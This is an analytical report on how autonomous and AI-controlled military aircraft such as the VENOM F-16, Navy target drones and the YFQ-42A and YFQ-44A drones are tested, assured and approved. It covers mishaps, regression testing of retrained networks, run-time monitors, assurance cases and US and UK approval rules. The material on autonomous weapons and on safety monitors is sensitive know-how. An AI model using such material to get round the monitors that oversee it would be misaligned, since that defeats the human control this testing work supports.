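*AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the VENOM kit connects to the F-16's flight controls and mission systems without changing its core software, and that the pilot can switch between human and AI control. Much of the existing evidence about the F-16 therefore still applies. Engineers still have to show that the kit cannot send commands the aircraft should reject, but they do not have to requalify the flight-control software each time an agent changes.

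DARPA (2026) describes the July flights as part of its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme (AIR), which will use the VENOM aircraft. AIR covers combat beyond visual range, where opponents may be many kilometres apart and cannot see each other directly. An agent must act on partial, uncertain sensor data and cooperate with other aircraft. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* adds that AIR will also deal with concept drift, a form of distribution shift in which relationships learned in training stop holding. Smith (2026), in *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test*, reports that several agents are to fly in live scenarios and that DARPA wants to find out how far people can trust such systems. These are plans, and the published milestone is that an agent flew one modified F-16 with a pilot watching.

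### The Navy's target drones

The US Navy used the BQM-177A, a fast target drone that normally imitates cruise missiles, as a cheap, uncrewed surrogate running Shield AI's Hivemind autonomy software. In the first autonomous flight, in August 2025, control passed from the drone to Hivemind and back, the onboard systems communicated, and the drone manufacturer's updated control laws worked with the new software, according to Shield AI (2025). The Navy had cleared the flight through its airworthiness process.

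On 11 December 2025, two of the drones flew a mission off Point Mugu in California. Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes a live-virtual-constructive scenario in which a virtual F/A-18 fighter directed the drones to defend set patrol locations. The drones responded when two simulated adversaries moved towards those locations. The Navy said this was the first time it had flown a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the remote operator's sight.

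The step from August to December was sensible, since a drone must accept and return control reliably before anybody gives it a mission. The December test showed that two real aircraft could carry out directions from a third. It did not show whether the drones would detect a real adversary, and because the F/A-18 was simulated, there was no risk of a real collision with it. The public accounts don't include the number of runs or the success rate.

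### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft up to Emerald Flag

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside its fighters. The Air Force plans to have 500 ready for combat by 2032 and 1,000 in all. The two designs are the YFQ-42A Vengeance from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A Fury from Anduril. Aerotech News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* (2025) describes testing by the manufacturers, by independent evaluators at Edwards Air Force Base, and by the Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron-sized group of operators based in Nevada.

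The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A on 31 October. Losey (2025), in *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*, reports that Anduril spent extra time on its software so that the YFQ-44A could fly semi-autonomously from the start, which the company expected would speed up later tests. Anduril stressed that nobody was flying the aircraft with a stick and throttle, but this is not evidence of machine learning, since conventional autopilots have followed programmed routes for decades.

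Hivemind first flew on the YFQ-44A in February 2026. *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the test covered updates during the mission and some initial behaviours. By April, operators were running the aircraft alongside the test wing in an exercise at Edwards, according to *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (Edwards Air Force Base, 2026).

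A July exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada departed further from normal testing. Over several days, the operators flew repeated sorties and worked with crewed aircraft in local airspace. The Air Force's operational test centre observed under a new process that uses such exercises to inform fielding decisions earlier than usual, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*. The process gives testers realistic data sooner, but operators choose scenarios to learn about tactics, and those scenarios may leave large parts of the operational design domain untested. Testers therefore need to record the conditions of every sortie and fill the gaps with tests of their own.

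In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A drone in flight. The pilot gave high-level instructions, and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). This test could expose problems that a ground operator would never meet, such as being too busy flying to notice that the drone has misunderstood an instruction. The Air Force did not say whether any such problem arose. It also did not disclose the manoeuvres or any details of the autonomy software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

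Shield AI later said that Hivemind had carried out the F-22 pilot's instructions and, within the same three weeks, had flown several CCAs in formation using tactics for combat beyond visual range (Defense Daily, *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*). The formation flight took place on 26 October. Shield AI did not say how many aircraft took part or which type they were.

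Both designs have also completed weapons tests. The Fury carried out a strike on a simulated target in July. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reports that the Vengeance fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Firing a real missile tests whether it leaves the aircraft cleanly, but because the target was digital, this did not test whether the aircraft can find and identify a real target.

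At the start of December 2026, two aircraft of each type flew about 1,785 miles from Creech to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed forces. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) describes a plan to include them in a combined attack with older and newer crewed fighters. Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations of the Experimental Operations Unit, expected to learn about trust between crews and drones, and about basics such as whether the radios and the targeting button work. The first reports cover only the journey, so there are no results to judge.

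The first purchasing decisions came before this stage. Shield AI received a production contract for its software in June 2026, before the F-22 and formation tests, and the Air Force had ordered both aircraft into production before Emerald Flag. The later trials can still change tactics, software and the size of future orders, but they came too late to affect the decision to buy the first aircraft.

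### How much of the autonomy is learned

Press releases use "AI", "autonomy" and "machine learning" almost interchangeably. The table separates what the public accounts describe as learned from what appears to be conventional software.

| Aircraft | Publicly described as learned | Apparently conventional | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A | The dogfighting agents | The safety trip system | How the 100,000 changed lines were divided |
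| VENOM F-16s | An AI agent that flies the aircraft, with no account of its training | The F-16's core software | The agent's design and the share of it that is learned |
| BQM-177A | No specific function | The drone's control laws | Which parts of Hivemind are learned |
| YFQ-44A | No specific function | Probably the basic flight control | Which parts of Hivemind are learned |
| YFQ-42A | No specific function | The autopilot | The content of its mission software |

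Shield AI has experience with learned agents from ACE, where it was an industry partner, but the version of Hivemind on a CCA may not use them. A hand-written planner could also reroute around a no-fly zone or hold formation, so only the X-62A flights are clear evidence about learned control in air combat. The CCA trials are mainly evidence about integration, command links and operations, which a learned system would also need.

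### Mishaps in 2025 and 2026

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in California. Nobody was hurt, but the crash destroyed the aircraft and stopped the type's flight tests until 21 May. The Air Force and General Atomics reviewed the accident together and found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to the company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). Engineers changed the software, and technical authorities endorsed the changes.

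The faulty autopilot was a new one, designed for fighter-like turns. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), the company's president, David Alexander, said it had flown only about 43 sorties, while the standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 on aircraft that do not manoeuvre hard. Even 43 flights without a failure would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the failure probability was below about 7% per flight. The 700,000 sorties could not lower that bound, because they tested different software on different aircraft.

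Trimble describes it as a non-linear inversion autopilot. This type of software uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to work backwards from the desired motion to the control movements that will produce it. If the model understates the aircraft's weight by 10%, a command for a 2 g pull produces only about 1.8 g. General Atomics has not said how large its error was.

This is conventional control engineering, and no public account mentions a learned component. The accident still matters for learned autonomy because the trusted backup in run-time assurance is often an autopilot, and the YFQ-42A's autopilot also contains the protections that keep the aircraft within its limits. A monitor that correctly rejected a learned planner's command would have handed control to the faulty software. Programmes therefore need to gather evidence that the conventional layers work before relying on them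 to contain a learned one.

According to Breaking Defense, Timothy Helfrich, the Air Force colonel in charge of buying fighters, said the response to the crash showed the value of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. Losing an uncrewed prototype is better than finding the same fault in combat. But tests reveal only the faults they trigger, and a trial with digital targets and cooperative radio links will not trigger all of them.

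The best-known mishap at sea is the July 2025 collision off California described in the previous section, in which one autonomous boat stalled and another ran over it. Testing one boat at a time could not have produced that accident. No official finding appears to be public. The reports mention a software fault but do not establish whether any learned component was involved, so other programmes cannot tell whether their own vehicles have the same weakness.

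### What a shared architecture does and does not carry over

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is a set of government-defined interfaces between autonomy software and vehicles. For example, the software might send a heading, speed and altitude in an agreed format that any compliant aircraft can read. A programme can then buy software and aircraft separately and replace either one. Shield AI (2026) says the Air Force can upgrade mission autonomy without redesigning the airframe, which reduces integration costs and preserves competition.

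Integration has become quick. By September 2025, Shield AI had flown Hivemind on 11 aircraft, and integrating it on one Airbus target drone had taken less than three months, according to Defense Daily's *Shield AI Flies Hivemind Autonomy Pilot Software On Airbus, Kratos Target Drones*. In a February announcement, Shield AI (2026) listed earlier A-GRA-aligned work on aircraft as different as a jet drone and a helicopter. The Air Force has integrated software from both Shield AI and Collins Aerospace on the two CCA designs, according to a news report excerpted in Instapundit's *SKYNET SMILES*, though this is a blog post and so a weak source.

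Two components can exchange valid messages and still form an unsafe system. An aircraft in a level turn has a turning radius of

*r* = *v*² / (*g*√(*n*² − 1)),

where *v* is its speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *n* is the load factor. Take two invented aircraft flying at 250 metres per second. One can pull 5 g and turns with a radius of about 1.3 kilometres. The other can pull 3 g and needs about 2.25 kilometres. Autonomy trained on the first aircraft might learn to turn away 1.5 kilometres before a boundary straight ahead, which leaves a margin of 200 metres. On the second aircraft, the same message in the same format takes it about 750 metres over the line.

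An interface standard could require each aircraft to report its turning limits, and well-designed software would use them. But a network trained with only one set of limits may not respond correctly to another. Delays also differ between aircraft. At 250 metres per second, an aircraft travels another 125 metres before responding if the delay is half a second longer. Moving the software to a different aircraft therefore calls for new closed-loop tests with that aircraft's dynamics, sensors and delays, even when every interface test passes.

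### Regression testing a retrained network

Regression testing means repeating tests that an earlier version passed, to check that a change has not broken anything. With conventional software, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects and repeat only the relevant tests. Retraining a neural network can change every weight, so any output might be different and engineers cannot reliably tell which tests they can skip. TaxiNet, for example, got worse overall when researchers retrained it with extra images of one intersection.

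An average can also rise while some behaviour gets worse. In this invented comparison, both versions of a controller fly the same 1,000 simulated scenarios:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passed | 880 | 20 |
| Old version failed | 50 | 50 |

The update fixed 50 scenarios and broke 20, raising the number passed from 900 to 930. The improvement is unlikely to be luck, because if the two versions were equally good, those 70 changed results would split at least this unevenly less than one time in 1,000. But if the 20 broken scenarios are all night flights near a boundary, the update has made the aircraft worse for a unit that flies mostly at night.

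A programme should accept an update only if the overall result does not get worse and no scenario linked to a serious loss changes from pass to fail without an explanation. The old and new versions should run each scenario with the same simulated wind and sensor noise, so that any change in the result comes from the software.

Rerunning old tests does not replace a fresh search for failures. If the tests never change, developers can also end up fitting the network to them. Suppose an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developers try 20 such versions and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. An independent team can reduce this risk by keeping some scenarios hidden from the developers and replacing any it reveals.

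### Deciding which evidence an update invalidates

The conditional evidence in Assured Autonomy offers a way to decide what to retest after a software change. Testers should record what each finding depends on, such as a particular set of weights, a sensor or a model of the aircraft. When an update changes one of these, the finding lapses until somebody checks it again.

| Earlier evidence | After retraining on the same aircraft | After moving unchanged software to another aircraft |
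|---|---|---|
| Tests of the airframe and flight controls | Still valid | Does not transfer |
| Hazard analysis that treated the network as a black box | Still valid if commands and safeguards are the same | Review for the new safeguards and control structure |
| Proof of a run-time assurance filter | Still valid, but measure again how often it intervenes | Repeat with the new aircraft model |
| Proof about the network's outputs alone | Repeat | Still valid if the inputs mean the same |
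| Success rates in simulation and flight | Repeat | Repeat |
| False-alarm rate of a novelty monitor | Recalibrate if the training data or monitored network changed | Recalibrate if the sensors or scenes differ |
| Crews' experience in exercises | Check that the behaviour they rely on is the same | Crews have to learn the new combination |

A fighter pilot who has learned over ten sorties that a drone always turns away to the left may leave room for it on that side. A software update that makes the drone turn right can pass every test of the drone alone and still create a hazard for the pilot.

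Engineers can sometimes reuse part of the old evidence by bounding how much the network's estimates have changed. In the simplified taxiing example, the controller keeps the aircraft within its limit as long as the perception error stays below 2 metres. Suppose extensive tests supported an error limit of 1 metre for the old network. If the new network's estimate never differs from the old one's by more than 0.5 metres, its error is at most 1.5 metres and the controller's proof still applies. For small networks with a few numerical inputs, a verification tool may be able to prove such a bound. For camera images, engineers can only compare the two networks on recorded pictures, which gives statistical evidence that is of little use for scenes missing from the recordings.

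Replaying recorded flights has another limitation when the network chooses manoeuvres, because the recording shows only what happened after the old network's commands. If the new network would have turned the other way, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and only a simulator or a new flight can show the consequences.

### How much retesting fits into one night

Shield AI expects the Air Force eventually to fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, which summarises a Defense News report. An invented schedule shows what a team could check in that time. Assume that ten hours are available and each test lasts five minutes:

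| Retest | Runs in ten hours | 95% upper bound if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 simulators in parallel | 12,000 | 0.025% |
| One hardware-in-the-loop rig | 120 | 2.5% |
| Flights of the new version | 0 | None |

Simulation can catch regressions, but it cannot rule out faults that the simulator does not reproduce. When the updated aircraft flies, its safety therefore depends on the safeguards that the update did not change. The X-62A team relied on a trip system and a pilot who could take over. A CCA has no pilot aboard, and in combat an aircraft that disengages its autonomy may be lost even if the safeguard works.

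One intermediate step is to run the new version on the aircraft without giving it control, while the old version flies. NASA tested its contingency software this way before letting it command the drone. The new version receives real sensor data, with real delays, at little risk, and testers can examine every moment at which the two versions' outputs differ. The test doesn't show how the new version would handle the results of its own decisions, because those decisions are not carried out.

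Releasing an update gradually also limits the damage from a fault that testing missed. If a fault appears once in 200 flights and 500 aircraft each fly once with the update on the first day, the fleet can expect two or three failures that day. If only ten aircraft receive the update and each flies once a day, the first failure would take about 20 days on average, and the Air Force could withdraw the update while the other 490 still flew the old version. Twenty days is a long time to hold back an update that counters a new enemy tactic, so commanders would need a rule, agreed in advance, for when an operational need justifies a faster release.

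## Assembling the evidence and deciding whether to field the system

The safety argument must be written down, because whether a software update can go out early depends on which parts of the argument it affects. In an assurance case, engineers state a claim about the system, break it into smaller claims, and link each one to the proofs, tests or monitors that support it.

### What the case has to join together

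*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard top claim for US defence programmes: when people use the system within its stated scope, it will meet its goals, and its risks will stay acceptable throughout its life. Most of the team works in the Pentagon's AI office, but the proposal is not department policy. Under the framework, a system is assured only when its stakeholders have enough confidence in this claim and have accepted the case for it, so test results alone cannot make a system assured.

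They also want to combine reviews that specialists now do separately. In their example, a security team looks for familiar software weaknesses, and a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group checks whether someone could make the robot move dangerously by feeding it a misleading image, so the robot passes both reviews.

The case also has to connect its evidence so that where a proof, a test or a monitor stops providing support, another kind of evidence provides it.

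### A short case for an aircraft that must keep its distance

Take an invented uncrewed aircraft with a learned planner, a monitor and a backup controller. The top claim is that it never comes within 600 metres of another aircraft. As in the earlier handover example, it needs 2 seconds to detect the danger and switch, and 10 seconds to manoeuvre, at a closing speed of 100 metres per second. With 570 metres added for an unexpected turn and position errors, it must detect the other aircraft at

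600 + 100 × (2 + 10) + 570 = 2,370 metres.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption that would defeat it if false |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft detects others at 2,370 metres or more | Flight trials of the sensors | The weather is no worse than in the trials, and other aircraft are not hiding |
| The monitor rejects every plan that would break the 600-metre limit | Proof about the checking software | Others close at no more than 100 metres per second and turn no faster than 3 degrees per second |
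| The backup takes over within 2 seconds | Hardware-in-the-loop tests with a heavily loaded processor | The fielded computer carries no greater load |
| The backup finishes its manoeuvre within 10 seconds | Reachability analysis and flight tests | Weight, wind and control response stay within the model's range |

The safety argument depends on the monitor and the backup, so none of the sub-claims concerns the learned planner. The planner matters for a separate claim, that the aircraft completes its mission without constant interventions.

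Reviewers should also challenge the step from the sub-claims to the top claim. All four sub-claims could be true and the aircraft could still come too close to another if it met two at once and turned away from one towards the other. The engineers then have to add a sub-claim about encounters with several aircraft or limit the aircraft to airspace where such encounters cannot happen.

Rough numbers show where more work would help. Suppose the sensors miss the other aircraft in one encounter in 100, the other aircraft breaks the assumption about its motion in one in 200, and the handover and the backup each fail in one in 1,000. The probability that at least one of these happens is at most

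0.01 + 0.005 + 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.017,

whether or not the failures are independent. A flawless proof of the checking software contributes zero to this sum, so a better proof cannot reduce it. Better sensors could remove more than half of it.

A programme gains most by drafting the case before testing starts. IDA's *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (2019), a briefing from a research institute that advises the Pentagon, works backwards from the desired case to the arguments, the evidence, the measurements and finally the instruments on the test vehicle. For the aircraft above, working backwards would show early that every flight has to record the distance at which the sensors first detected the other aircraft. A team that recorded only the closest approach would have to repeat the flights.

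### Evidence that can lapse during a mission

Evidence that depends on certain conditions supports a claim only while a monitor confirms that those conditions hold. A static assurance case records the conditions for people to read, while in a dynamic assurance case, software re-evaluates the claims when a condition changes.

Suppose haze cuts the aircraft's detection range to 2,000 metres. The first sub-claim no longer holds, and the top claim falls with it. But the software can recalculate what the aircraft may still do. With 2,000 metres available, the closing speed can be at most

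(2,000 − 600 − 570)/12 ≈ 69 metres per second.

The aircraft may therefore continue where traffic is slow enough but must leave other airspace. A static case would show only that the aircraft was outside its approved conditions.

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, by SGT researchers who worked on this part of the programme, argues that the written argument and the numbers should change at different times. The written argument is mainly meant to convince people, so the researchers would revise it between missions. During a mission, updates go to the vehicle's own software, which needs them as logic or numbers.

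*Assured Autonomy: Path Toward Living With Autonomous Systems We Can Trust* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) reports the findings of three workshops separate from DARPA's programme. One finding was that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, and that its writers should state plainly what it does not guarantee.

Neema's illustrative targets for dynamic assurance were 10 items of conditional evidence in Phase 1, 100 in Phase 2 and 1,000 in Phase 3. More items let a case cover a more complicated vehicle, but they also create more chances for a false alarm. Suppose a monitor checks each item and wrongly reports a broken condition 1% of the time, independently of the others:

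| Items of conditional evidence | Share of the time with no false alarm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

A vehicle that stopped whenever any item lapsed would almost never move in Phase 3. With 1,000 items, avoiding false alarms 99% of the time would require each monitor to be wrong no more than about once in 100,000 checks. The software therefore has to work out which claims still hold without the lapsed item, for example because a second sensor supports the same claim. DARPA does not appear to have published how many items any team's case handled, or how well the software performed when several lapsed together.

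### Putting a number on the taxiing claim

SGT's team turned one claim about the taxiing aircraft into a probability, which software recalculates as the aircraft moves. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019) use the term "assurance property" for something that should be true, such as "the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline". The "assurance measure" is the probability that the property is true, given everything observed so far.

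That earlier paper covers the perception network alone. The system-level study modelled the network, the controller and the aircraft's motion together, using a dynamic Bayesian network. This is a model that carries probabilities forward in time and corrects them with each new observation. It works in four steps:

1. Divide the width of the runway into nine intervals, seven of which lie within 2 metres of the centreline.
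2. Predict how probable each interval is now, from the previous probabilities and the perception network's last estimates of offset and heading. The researchers fitted these predictions to simulated taxi runs.
3. Correct the prediction with the current camera image. A set of 280 decision trees estimates the interval from the picture, and a detector for unusual images tells the model when not to trust it.
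4. Add up the probabilities of the seven inner intervals.

A simplified example with two intervals, inside and outside the limit, shows the correction. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that the aircraft is outside, and the new image is four times as probable if it is outside as if it is inside. The chance rises to

(0.1 × 4)/(0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.31.

The model can also predict ahead without new images. The team used six steps of 0.33 seconds, about 2 seconds in total, because an aircraft that has crossed the 2-metre limit could leave the runway in about that time. In the paper's illustrated scenario, the model estimated with about 95% confidence that the aircraft was within the limit, which matched its true position in the simulator.

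The researchers treated the claim as failed once the probability of being outside reached 30%. They compared the model's assessments with those based on the perception network's own estimate of the offset, for networks trained in different conditions. A perfect method would score 100% in every column.

| Network trained in | Tested in | Network: safe positions / violations recognised | Model: safe positions / violations recognised |
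|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Clear, 07:30 | 85% / 95% | 100% / 100% |
| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Clear, 10:15 | 83% / 87% | 100% / 100% |
| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Overcast, 07:30 | 87% / 85% | 100% / 100% |
| Clear weather | Overcast, 12:15 | 100% / 1% | 80% / 99% |
| Clear weather | Clear, 11:45 | 100% / 20% | 98% / 80% |

The fourth row is the strongest evidence for the method. Under cloud, the network trained in clear weather classified almost every violation as safe. The model caught nearly all of them, but it also gave a false warning at one in five safe positions. In the last row, the model still missed a fifth of the violations.

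Asaadi and his co-authors call themselves cautiously optimistic, which seems right. They ran all the tests in simulation at a constant taxiing speed, and they do not report how many runs each row is based on. The perfect scores may come from long series of nearly identical images.

Engineers chose the 30% threshold by judgement, aiming to prevent runway excursions without stopping too often. If a missed violation causes a loss *M* and a needless intervention causes a loss *F*, intervening is worthwhile once the probability of a violation exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). A threshold of 0.3 therefore implies that *M* is about 2.3 times *F*. That ratio can be reasonable for a 2-metre limit with more pavement beyond it, but it would be reckless if the limit were the pavement edge.

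The threshold may also have a weakness. The researchers chose a form of model that spreads its probability evenly when its inputs are unlike anything in its data. If that means an equal share for each of the nine intervals, the two outer ones together receive 2/9, or 22%, which is below the 30% threshold, so the claim would still count as satisfied. A safer rule would also intervene when the probabilities are spread too widely to be informative.

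The results also do not show whether the model's confidence percentages are accurate. When the model reports 95% confidence that the aircraft is inside the limit, the aircraft should be inside it about 95% of the time. The table reports how well the model separates safe positions from violations, and a model can do that well even if its percentages are consistently too high. Testers should check the percentages against recorded positions from real taxi runs before an approving official relies on them.

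In the demonstration system, software converted the probability into commands to continue, slow down or stop, and displayed it to the safety observers on board. This made the model part of the vehicle's safety equipment, so it also needs an assurance case.

### Who approves a US system

The required approvals depend partly on whether the vehicle is a weapon. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets policy for weapons with autonomous functions, including armed vehicles that people operate remotely. It does not apply to unarmed platforms, so an unarmed version of the aircraft above would not need approval under it, no matter how much of its software was learned.

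According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, countries have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must review most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second.

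Some weapons are exempt, such as those that defend a ship against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official account of the current directive, adds that commanders and operators remain responsible for using these weapons with appropriate care and according to the law of war.

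The Department of Defense's directive sets qualitative grounds for approval. Testing has to show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an adaptive adversary, and the design has to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. If the system changes after operational testing, the directive requires further verification and testing to determine whether critical safety features have deteriorated. This requirement is directly relevant to retrained networks, but the directive does not specify how many tests are enough.

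These rules may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an updated directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that, to keep pace with AI. No new version appears to be public, but a programme should check for one before relying on the 2023 text. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that an earlier Pentagon order on AI had already implied a reassessment of the department's previous restraints.

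Part of the debate is about definitions, which determine whether a system needs the senior review. CSIS wants the definition to cover the whole chain of software and sensors that finds and attacks a target, because the decisive learned component may be on a different machine from the missile. Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

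Operational testing is a separate requirement. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) issued Manual 5000.101, on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, in December 2024. Testers judge whether a system is effective and suitable when ordinary units use it, and they are supposed to keep evaluating it as its software changes. For the largest programmes, federal law requires operational tests before full-rate production but allows a smaller initial production run before them. The Air Force could therefore order its first uncrewed fighters before their large exercises.

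An aircraft also needs airworthiness approval, whether or not it carries weapons. Each military service has its own authority, which compares the design with criteria such as those in MIL-HDBK-516C. Good evidence about one safeguard may only partly satisfy a criterion, as the earlier barrier filter example showed. Under the military's system safety standard, the more serious the remaining risk, the more senior the official who must accept it.

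### The UK rules and the civil standard

The UK Ministry of Defence published the first part of JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it covers AI across defence, including taxiing networks and maintenance tools as well as weapons. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to manage ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life. Aircraft must also meet the military aviation regulator's existing requirement for a safety case. UK programmes are therefore used to arguing from claims and evidence, though a conventional safety case is not updated automatically during flight.

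None of these US or UK texts sets a numerical threshold that every system must meet. Kapusta and colleagues likewise leave acceptable levels of performance and risk to each programme. A universal threshold would make little sense, because one failure in 1,000 runs might be tolerable for a small survey drone but unacceptable for a large aircraft over a town. Without one, however, two officials can reach different decisions from the same evidence. Programmes can limit this by agreeing on their own thresholds before testing, when nobody yet knows which figure would let the system pass.

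The draft civil aviation standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324 (formerly AS6983), would not settle the matter either. Its first issue was planned for June 2026, but SAE International and EUROCAE do not appear to have announced its publication. Even once published, it would be a recommended practice, which an authority must recognise before a manufacturer can rely on it for certification. The first issue also excludes reinforcement learning, so it would not cover the X-62A's dogfighting agents or Boeing's collision-avoidance planner.

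### The case for moving faster

Senior officials argue that slow approval can also lead to deaths. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a command for autonomous warfare in September 2026, he said, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. An untested defence may fail, but troops have no defence of that kind while they wait for approval.

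A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September applies this reasoning to equipment for stopping hostile drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists its main rules:

- Commanders have to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment.
- Officials who refuse a request have to give a signed explanation.
- If an official has not answered within 30 days, the applicant has to notify Hegseth's office.
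- Officials have to use relevant approvals and test results from other parts of the government.
- Where tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim, conditional or time-limited approval while the paperwork continues.

The memo covers only counter-drone systems and does not change the rules on when troops may use them. Much of it seems sound. Repeating a test that another service has already done under the same conditions adds little evidence, and an official who refuses a request should be able to explain why.

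Under the Pentagon announcement published by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This rule is harder to apply to systems with learned components. If officials do not count retraining as a change of configuration, because the code and purpose stay the same, the rule could prevent a review that the new version needs. Test results from another unit raise a similar problem, because they may depend on a climate or type of target that the new user does not face.

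### Thin evidence and less independent oversight

DOT&E is supposed to be independent of the people who develop and buy a system, and its director reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said the office was doing redundant work outside its legal duties and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. About half as many people now have to carry out the same legal duties, while more programmes need testers who understand machine learning.

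Other reforms would bring testing closer to the organisations that want the equipment. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a plan to speed up testing and fielding autonomous systems, and names a task force that would handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a new robotics command its own authority to conduct operational tests. Testers who work beside operators can learn about problems sooner and use more realistic scenarios, but they may find it harder to report that a system is not ready when their own commander is waiting for it.

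The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published some evidence on current practice in October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), auditors surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. They asked about the department's non-binding 2021 principles for responsible AI.

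| Answer | Projects out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| Requirements were not aligned with the principles | 4 |
| The official did not know whether monitoring would continue after deployment | 3 |

The first figure is not necessarily bad news, because a team that has found risks may have looked harder than one that has not. Some projects were also at an early stage, and ten projects cannot represent 300. Most of the teams had at least begun to follow the principles. The third figure is the most worrying for learned systems, because evidence that holds only under certain conditions is of little use if nobody keeps checking those conditions. KJZZ also reports that the office responsible for education on the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest.

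### When more testing is worth the delay

An invented example shows that the answer can depend on how long the system will be useful. A unit is losing four vehicles a month to drones. A new autonomous defence has an 80% chance of working, in which case it would save two vehicles a month. There is a 20% chance that it has a hidden fault and would cost three more. If the unit fields it now, the expected saving is

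0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 vehicle a month.

Suppose that three more months of testing would certainly reveal the fault if the system had it, and that the unit would then reject the system. Testing first would save no vehicles for three months, then an expected 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 vehicles a month.

| Months from now | Expected saving if fielded now | Expected saving if tested first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
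| 6 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 12 | 14.4 |

If the enemy is likely to change tactics within six months, the unit should field the system now. If it expects to use the system for a year, testing first saves more vehicles. The example assumes that nobody would notice the fault during use. If the unit would spot it within a month and switch the system off, fielding now would be better even over a full year.

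That favours the memo's interim approvals, if the unit can detect the fault quickly. An interim approval should therefore specify the conditions it depends on, who monitors them, and what result would end it. For a learned system, it should also identify the exact version of the network, so that retraining requires a new decision.
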